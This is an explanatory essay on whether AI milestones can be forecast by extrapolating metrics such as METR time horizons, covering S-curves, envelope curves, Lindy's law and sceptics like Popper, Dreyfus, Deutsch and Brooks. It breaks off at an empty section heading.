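# Can AI milestones be forecast from steady progress?

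## What it takes to forecast a milestone from a trend

People who forecast artificial intelligence usually want to predict when a milestone will happen. A milestone is a definite achievement that either has or has not happened, such as an AI system first carrying out a month-long software project alone or first proving a particular open theorem. Because a milestone provides no data to plot until it happens, researchers plot a metric, a quantity they measure repeatedly over the years, such as the speed of aircraft or the score of AI systems on a test. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to a metric's past values and continuing that curve into the future. To forecast a milestone this way, the forecaster also has to work out how the metric relates to the milestone.

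Forecasters can also use expert judgement, collected through surveys of researchers, prediction markets, or websites that pool many people's estimates. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, was 2116.

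First-principles reasoning starts from what a task requires. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil put the human brain's computing power at around 10^16 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. His estimate for the brain gave him a level to reach, but he still needed a trend to get a date, and he used Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works better for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and that first-principles reasoning works better for tasks that AI cannot do at all, where there are no useful scores to extrapolate.

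Erdil's own attempt shows how rough the second method is. Evolution cannot have used more than about 10^45 operations to find the brain's learning algorithm, and humanity has so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 on AI. If the amount AI developers need is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, giving them up to a 20% chance of reaching it. Erdil halves that to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure is probably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

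### How AI models are made and measured

Most AI forecasts now concern general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of making one in the second International AI Safety Report. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a huge amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

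Developers then refine the base model, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to rewarded outputs. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so the model can train on a great many problems without a human grader. This kind of training produced reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

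Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run a model. Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same performance with less compute. For instance, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute.

Researchers track the results with several metrics. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate (run out of room for improvement) within one to three years.

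A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, a statistical model that places the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. When several models have results on the same benchmarks, comparing those results shows which benchmarks are harder. These overlaps allow an old model to be compared with a new one even if they have no test in common. The index number means little by itself, and Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

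Time horizon has a more familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and taking people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock. AI agents (models with tools and the software to use them) then attempted each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline for each model:

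probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as t grows, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The probability of success is therefore one half when t equals h, the model's time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. These are human working times, and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

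### Four parts, each of which can fail

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation METR, went on to make a forecast with all the parts such a forecast needs. The metric was time horizon, and the fitted trend was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The threshold, the level of the metric at which they expected the milestone, was one month of work, or 167 hours. They also argued that crossing the threshold would matter, because a new employee takes roughly a month to learn the job and become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the background to a task as an employee does. Extending the trend gave a central date of mid-2029.

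The metric can stop measuring progress before AI reaches the threshold. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours, a tenth of the threshold, are unreliable with the present tasks. In a progress report, METR (2026) had already described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. AI can keep improving past that point, but nobody can measure the improvement with this metric until someone builds and times longer tasks.

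A metric can also measure less than its name suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that a horizon describes capability on software tasks, and that its meaning depends on the particular suite of tasks. In a note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) reports that when it applied the method elsewhere, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

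Even a sound metric can fail to track the milestone. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to grade repairs to real software. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of such software would reject roughly half of the AI-written repairs that pass. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the benchmark score perfectly and still been wrong about when AI would do the maintainers' work. For similar reasons, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

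Forecasters also have to choose a threshold, including whose month of work should count. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make repairs to METR's own code. An error of that size does not ruin a forecast if growth is exponential.

### The arithmetic of arrival

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. A metric that stands at some present level will, after a time t, have reached that level multiplied by 2^(t / doubling time). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the arrival time:

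arrival time = log₂(threshold / present level) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the present level is the number of doublings still to come. For example, with invented numbers, if the present level is 5 hours and the threshold is 160 hours, the ratio is 32, which is five doublings. If the threshold should have been four times higher, reaching it would take two more doublings.

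| Threshold (toy example) | Doublings to go | Arrival at a 7-month doubling time | Arrival at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 5 | 35 months | 20 months |
| 640 hours | 7 | 49 months | 28 months |

The fourfold mistake adds two doublings, which take 14 months at the slower pace and 8 at the faster one. It would add the same two doublings if the threshold were a thousand times further away. The faster the growth, the less a wrong threshold shifts the forecast date. With a doubling time of ten years, the same mistake would mean a delay of two decades.

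*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimates that a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the forecast arrival date by only about two years, because tenfold is 3.3 doublings at seven months each. The gap between contractors and maintainers would shift the date by 16 to 29 months. Requiring agents to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% makes their horizons four to six times shorter, which adds 14 to 18 months.

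An error in the rate multiplies the whole forecast, so its effect grows with the distance to the milestone. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four takes 15 months off the nearer toy forecast and 21 off the further one. When METR fitted its trend to models from 2024 and 2025 alone, the forecast date for the month-long threshold moved about two and a half years earlier. The problem is worse if the doubling time itself changes as progress continues. A timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. According to METR, changing that setting alone can move the forecast for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

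### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The formula assumes that growth stays exponential until the threshold. Many quantities instead follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off at a limit. Bengio and colleagues contrast the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at around 500 knots, with Moore's law, which held for five decades.

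The two shapes are hard to tell apart early on, and the equation for the commonest S-curve, the logistic curve, shows why. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

rate of growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99 and the curve is an exponential for all practical purposes. At 10% of the ceiling the bracket is still 0.9. Only at half the ceiling, the turning point, does the curve stop getting steeper. Early measurements therefore give a good estimate of k and almost none of L. The authors also construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and only then begin to brake. For these, even an unlimited number of perfect measurements from the early phase would leave the ceiling unknown.

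Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to find a turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues recount that others went on announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper on COVID-19 predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but little more than a year later the count was at least ten times that.

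In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. They claimed only that the data could not rule out a plateau. METR objects that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings, and later measurements support this. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 measured 4 hours 49 minutes that December, though with a very wide margin of error, and by the following May METR was worried about measurements above 16 hours.

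The second idea in Ge and colleagues is more promising. They treat a model's ability as the product of separate technologies, base models and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. As one curve flattens, the next starts to rise steeply. The overall trend, called the envelope curve, can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving, but growth stops if they don't.

Growth could also be faster than exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same results, finds that four curve shapes fit equally well but give different forecasts. Under ordinary exponential growth, AI would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033, while one accelerating curve gives a range that starts in July 2028.

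### The question in dispute

There are three positions on whether forecasters can date AI milestones from the steady improvement of AI metrics. The first is that anyone with a good metric, a sensible threshold and a measured doubling time can estimate a milestone's date. The second is that some milestones require a missing theory, an idea or explanation that nobody has yet and that improving existing methods will not supply, so no trend can be used to predict when they will come. The third is that progress is smooth, but nobody can tell in advance which level of a metric will bring which achievement.

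## The case that trends predict milestones

People who hold the first position accept that every method eventually stops improving, but they think a forecaster can often ignore which method is in use, because another usually replaces it. Technology forecasters turned this idea into a technique in the 1960s, and the physicist Robert Ayres was among its main defenders. In *Technological Forecasting*, a guide for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, Gonod (1990) names Ayres's 1969 textbook as basic reading in the field.

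### Envelope curves

The technique is to extend an envelope curve into the future. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a report for NATO's aerospace advisers, explains how to draw one. The forecaster chooses a function, such as fast transport, and plots the performance of each technology that has served it. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the envelope runs along the outside of these curves, touching each in turn. In the invented example below, three methods follow logistic curves with different ceilings.

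| Year | Method A (ceiling 10) | Method B (ceiling 100) | Method C (ceiling 1,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | close to 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 20 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 |

On a chart where each step up the vertical axis means ten times the performance, these would look like three overlapping S-curves, each higher and further to the right than the last. The best results in years 0, 20 and 40 would lie on a straight line.

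In year 20, someone who studies only method A sees it at 90% of its ceiling and predicts that performance will stay at about 10. The envelope forecaster sees that the best performance has grown tenfold in twenty years and predicts 100 for year 40. The second prediction is right, even though the method that will reach 100 is still ten times worse than B in year 20.

The example works because C arrives on time. Hetman lists this among the technique's assumptions, saying that development has a kind of inertia and that each new system takes over before the old one has used up its possibilities. If C came twenty years later, performance would stay between 90 and 100 from year 40 to year 60. Hetman's own illustration, a curve of transport speeds, shows how the assumption can fail. The curve climbs from trains and cars through aircraft and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft,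 on a time axis that ends at 2000. Neither of the last two has come into use.

An envelope predicts a level of performance, so forecasting a milestone also requires a threshold, which is sometimes set by physics. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains that smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but making low-carbon steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was therefore worth little, while raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth a fortune. Several inventors saw the opportunity. Henry Bessemer reached the required temperature in the 1850s by blowing air through molten iron, which burned the carbon in it and released the extra heat he needed. Ayres concludes that experts foresaw most major breakthroughs but that their exact timing is very hard to predict.

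### Computing power as the curve

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this kind of reasoning to AI, with computing power as the metric and the human brain as the threshold. In a 1998 paper he started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s.

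Ray Kurzweil used a different method to estimate the brain's computing power at around 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16, or 200 times Moravec's estimate. If computing power doubles every two years, computers would take about 15 years longer to reach Kurzweil's figure than Moravec's. Kurzweil also plotted the computing power that a fixed sum could buy through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected another technology to continue the trend when chips reached their limits.

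The best-known argument for why enough computing power should lead to intelligence comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. Search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually beat those programs by a wide margin. Sutton's argument gives a reason to expect that developers will find uses for cheaper computation, but he does not say how much computation intelligence would require or when developers would achieve it.

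Erdil breaks the comparison with the brain into four requirements, which makes it easier to check. The system needs about 10^15 operations per second to run and 10^24 operations to train, which is the same rate sustained over the roughly one billion seconds a person has lived by age 30. It also needs as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm at least as good as the brain's. The Biological Anchors forecast also based its compute estimates partly on the brain. By March 2025, Erdil thought, developers had enough compute and data for most tasks, and the largest training runs had passed 10^24 operations about two years earlier. He took the absence of superhuman AI as evidence that the algorithms were still worse than the brain's in many domains. If he is right, Moravec and Kurzweil had a threshold for only some of the requirements.

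### Outputs and inputs

Forecasters can extend trends in AI outputs or inputs. Outputs are results such as benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons. Inputs are the compute, money, researchers' time and better algorithms that developers put in. A forecaster can extrapolate an output without knowing why it improves, and the effects of new methods show up in the scores without anyone having to predict them. Input forecasts need a second step that converts the input into performance, but they can give warning of a change in the performance trend.

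Suppose that each year developers use four times as much compute and algorithmic progress makes each calculation three times as effective. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If the money runs out and compute stops growing, but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time rises to 7.6 months. Someone who tracks budgets could anticipate that slowdown before it shows up in scores.

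In oil refining, an older case, each improvement cost much more to develop than the one before. As Ayres recounts, refiners introduced a process for cracking heavy oil into petrol in 1913, and better ones in 1922, 1936 and 1942. The later three improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25%, but they cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop, compared with $92,000 for the first. Performance stopped improving after 1942.

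Erdil objects to extrapolating from outputs because people who start from what AI can do now tend to imagine a better version of the same thing. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which seemed central by 2025. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. At the rate they described, getting there would take a century or more.

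Erdil criticizes a more recent forecast, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu counted 20% of tasks as exposed to language models and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, so AI would make 4.6% of all tasks about 15% cheaper. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for slightly better versions of existing models, but objects that it leaves out every task AI could not yet do.

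Of these examples, only Hanson's closely resembles trend extrapolation, and his metric was experts' impressions. Ng and Acemoglu worked from a list of present abilities and did not fit a curve to scores. For a task AI cannot yet do, Erdil would ask how much compute and data the task needs, and how good the brain's algorithm for it is. He expects AI to match people sooner at scientific reasoning than at movement and perception, where the brain's algorithms are highly efficient. His approach is more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive than for dating them. He also expects sudden jumps, like the one in mathematics when reasoning models appeared, which a smooth curve fitted to earlier scores would miss.

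### Knowing that a curve must flatten

A common reply to any AI trend is that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, or sigmoids. Scott Alexander agrees, but argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) that knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when a trend will level off. He gives examples of forecasters who predicted a plateau too soon. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* made much the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In his top example, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model released overshot it.

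A list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early proves little without a count of the plateaus they predicted correctly. The tendency of fitted S-curves to level off too low is better evidence. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on energy forecasting, confirms this tendency for the standard techniques.

Better techniques can sometimes predict when a trend will flatten. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), by Wagenvoort and three colleagues, tests forecasts for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The forecasts are typically within a factor of two, even when they start from 5% diffusion and look decades ahead. These results are an exception to Alexander's argument, but they concern adoption, which cannot exceed the number of possible users. Nobody has a comparable figure for the limit on AI capability.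 The sample also leaves out technologies that never matured.

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will go on for about as long as it has gone on already. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor would need extraordinary luck to arrive in the final hour of the wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely. The version he uses for AI amounts to this:

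chance of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)

T is how long the process has lasted so far. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so T is seven years. The median forecast is that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. At a doubling every seven months, going from a 16-hour time horizon to METR's month-long threshold of 167 hours would take about two years. On these assumptions, the trend has a 78% chance of lasting long enough to get there.

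The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says T should be measured from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR found a faster trend when it fit only models from 2024 and 2025 than when it fit models since 2019. If the last change came in 2024, T is two years and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, because Lindy's law doesn't predict its direction.

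He says people who predict a plateau bear the burden of proof, and should either model data-centre construction and algorithmic progress or explain why they reject the default. A commenter on the forum post *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* is more cautious, concluding that unless people know when growth will end, they need to prepare equally for it to stop tomorrow or continue almost indefinitely.

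### Waiting for the next paradigm

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics, think large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will stop improving much before they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They think AGI needs a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how long the new paradigm would take.

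He lists the discoveries that led to current models. Neural networks date from the 1950s, multi-layer networks from 1967 and modern deep learning from 2010. The transformer, the network design that language models use, followed in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. By Lindy's law, the median wait for another advance as big as the transformer is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For one as big as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

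The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the short waits. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the smaller advance and more than 48 for the larger. Alexander's own list contains a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 2009 would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving the following year. Alexander can answer that the field was tiny for most of that period. He expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will increasingly do research too. His figures also depend on the assumption that one more paradigm is enough.

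The last step of his argument matters most for trend forecasting. He thinks a new paradigm would probably start at the level language models had reached and improve at the same rate, so the trend would barely pause. While adding compute still works, companies have little reason to gamble on something else. Once it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out ideas they already have. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went on scaling up, and the industry has already built the data centres.

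The data centres would still be there, but Alexander gives no strong reason why a different design should improve at the old rate, and existing ideas for one may not work. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed one possible difficulty, which is building an AI that keeps learning after its release. One, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that developers can't turn a model trained by imitation into such a learner and would have to train for continued learning from the start. Another replied that companies have little use for such an AI while they train a new model every couple of months, and would try much harder to build one if scaling stopped producing gains.

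### Curves drawn afterwards

Alexander's own example of an envelope is the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets, and then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Until then, the envelope would have seemed to predict future speeds reliably.

The main objection to this approach is that people usually draw envelopes after the event, for fields in which successors turned up, so the finished curves don't show how often successors fail to appear. Hetman noticed that the literature had repeated the same examples for a decade and doubted that the technique was making progress. Gonod objects that an envelope cannot forecast a breakthrough in processes. His example is large centralised computer systems, which seemed a rational investment until the microprocessor, which nobody had foreseen,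 made them obsolete. A defender can reply that the technique is only meant to forecast a level of performance, but such a forecast would have been little help to the buyers of those systems.

Ayres himself came to doubt that growth would continue. In *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006), he recalls defending envelope curves by arguing that the economy has a lot of inertia, but then argues that US growth could soon stop altogether. The biggest efficiency gains in power stations and engines had come before 1970, and he saw nothing to replace them. A severe recession followed within two years, but growth then resumed, so his turning point could go on Alexander's list of plateaus declared too early.

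Defenders can answer the objection by fixing the trend line in advance and comparing it with later results. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. Extending that trend from o3's 110-minute horizon gives a horizon of six or seven hours by May 2026, and by then METR was warning about measurements above 16 hours. The forecast was too low, which is not the error that critics of extrapolation expected. The test was short, though, and progress during it didn't require a replacement for language models.

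Forecasters can also look for the conditions that make a successor technology likely. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the ramjet's top speed, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay to go beyond it. AI, by contrast, has plenty of investment, and the human brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible.

Nuclear fusion also had a proof of possibility, the hydrogen bomb. Ayres writes that after the bomb, most scientists assumed a fusion reactor would be not much harder to build than a fission one. Then they discovered instabilities in the hot plasma. Research made slow progress, but in 1987 the earliest date for a practical power plant was still getting later every year.

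## The case that a missing theory makes the date unknowable

Some people argue that human-level AI depends on an idea nobody has yet, so we can't predict when it will arrive from the improvement of today's systems. They have in mind cases like fusion, where physicists could not have worked out from the trend in past results what they still had to learn about hot plasma.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

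The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument for this in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to know the laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, sets out his steps. The core of the argument is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
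3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had separately proved that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results. He applied the conclusion to developments only so far as new knowledge influences them, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

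Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point in *After Virtue*, a 1981 book of moral philosophy. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, explains that he thought nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because describing it in advance would have meant inventing it. He called this radical conceptual innovation and listed it as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are people's inability to predict their own decisions, the game-like way they respond to each other, and pure chance. MacIntyre still thought more modest predictions were possible, and that people need them to plan their lives.

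Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, nobody knows it now. Similarly, students don't know the answers to exam questions they can't answer, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article grants that history will probably bring many discoveries nobody expects, but this is a conjecture based on experience. It also mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

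The television example separates what an invention does from how it works. Popper and MacIntyre show that nobody can describe how an undiscovered idea works, but their argument doesn't rule out predicting what it will achieve. Someone who had never imagined a wheel could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

The argument also doesn't rule out predicting a date. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, because many separate events average out. The timing of inventions can average out in the same way. Suppose a hypothetical milestone requires a series of ideas, each arriving at random after the one before, and the series takes ten years on average.

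| Ideas needed | Average wait for each | Total time, nine times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 weeks | 8.4 to 11.7 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 5.4 to 15.7 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 6 months to 30 years |

When a milestone depends on a hundred small ideas, a forecaster who knows the average wait between ideas can predict its date well, even without knowing what any of the ideas are. That average is almost useless when the milestone depends on one large idea, and in practice the forecaster wouldn't even have it, because nobody knows the average wait for an idea unlike any before it.

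Popper's argument alone doesn't make the date of an AI milestone unknowable. A sceptic also has to show that the milestone needs a few large ideas, and that nobody can judge how much work those ideas will take without knowing what they are. Both are claims about AI that we can't settle through philosophy.

### Climbing towards the sky

Around 1960, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that AI's early successes meant much. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI for nearly fifty years, credits him in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) with identifying the "first step fallacy", which is to treat limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. A familiar illustration is someone climbing a tree in the hope of reaching the Moon. The climber's height is a good metric and it is rising, but extending the trend gives a worthless forecast.

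Dreyfus had collected examples in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. In machine translation, a researcher built the first automatic dictionary in 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. Bar-Hillel argued that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. In chess, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program Simon had written with two colleagues.

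Dreyfus also said that people have a vague awareness of a whole situation, can tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought digital programs could do none of this, and that progress on the harder kinds of thinking would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort.

Dreyfus was right that Simon's date was much too early. But when a computer did beat the world champion, in 1997, it relied on searching enormous numbers of moves and needed none of the abilities on Dreyfus's list. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do. Dreyfus had good evidence that the early programs were stuck, but it gave him little basis for judging whether they needed a new theory or just faster machines.

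### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch made a bolder claim in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*. He thinks that creating new explanations, the ability that sets human brains apart, is different in kind from everything else computers do, and that nobody can specify it the way programmers specify other functions. He still thinks the laws of physics guarantee that AGI is possible. In an extract on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he says that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

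If that is right, no metric of AI progress measures progress towards AGI, and a forecast depends on which metric the forecaster extrapolates. AI's general record would lead them to expect AGI soon, but a problem on which AI has made little progress would lead them to expect it in centuries. Deutsch thinks that extending a trend without a theory of what causes it amounts to believing in magic, so neither forecast has a good reason behind it.

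Deutsch wrote this in the year that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, started the deep learning boom. A reader in the forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* had already disputed his claim that the field had made no progress in six decades, citing probabilistic graphical models, which include some neural networks. Deutsch could reply that none of these systems creates explanations. But he offers no test of whether a machine is getting closer to doing so, which makes his claim very hard to check.

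He thinks a single idea might be enough to achieve AGI, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever", so he doesn't conclude that AGI is far away. He reasons that humans have general intelligence and apes don't, so the information needed to produce it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

### Aircraft, rockets and the gravity well

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who usually gives much later dates for human-level AI than other experts, explains why by comparing AI to flight. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* likens AI research in the decades after 1956 to work on balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to an engine light enough for powered flight. Brooks expects AI to transform the world as aircraft did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no amount of improvement to aircraft would achieve because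 it takes rockets, which work on different principles.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is (how hard it is to leave the planet). For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. If Earth were twice as wide, he says, chemical rockets probably couldn't put people in orbit, and if it were four times as wide, they might never be able to. Two hundred years ago nobody could have made a convincing case either way, because nobody knew how chemical reactions and gravity were related.

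The rocket equation, which Brooks doesn't use, shows why the depth matters so much:

starting mass / final mass = e^(speed needed / exhaust speed)

At a fixed density, the speed needed to reach orbit is proportional to the planet's diameter. If a rocket on Earth has to start with 15 times its final mass, a rocket on a planet twice as wide would need 15², or 225 times, and on a planet four times as wide it would need 15⁴, or about 50,000 times. A modest error in estimating the speed needed therefore becomes an enormous error in estimating the difficulty of the trip. People don't have an equivalent equation for calculating the difficulty of AI milestones.

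Brooks says he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy illustrates his position well but gives little evidence for it. Aircraft can't reach the Moon because wings and propellers need air, but Brooks doesn't identify anything that current AI needs and will run out of. A commenter on his essay adds that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas useful partial forms of intelligence lie between current AI and the human mind. The commenter prefers a comparison with chemistry. People once thought living matter needed a vital force, and chemists then made its components one by one.

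### Inventors jump between designs

Brooks's rockets are an example of a more general argument that the independent AI researcher Thane Ruthenis made in 2025. Evolution can turn one organism into another through small changes to the genome, as long as the organisms in between survive. Training similarly improves a neural network through small changes to its numbers. Human inventors have no such path to follow. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. If AGI requires a different design, developers could improve language models forever without reaching it.

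Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, replied that progress can be smooth even if designs don't change smoothly. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. The innovations affected almost every part of the model. Even the transformer, Ruthenis's example of a jump, combined several earlier ideas, and Kwa saw no clear break in the record of how well models predict text when the transformer appeared.

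Ruthenis accepted that performance often stays smooth through a change of design, and suggested that this is because a new approach usually begins as a poor prototype and people adopt it once it is slightly better than the old one. Early cars, for example, were only a little better than horses, despite working in a completely different way. This is how an envelope curve works. The jump between designs prevents a forecaster from knowing which method will come next, but it spoils a forecast of performance only if the next method arrives late or starts out far better than the old one.

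### Missing does not mean distant

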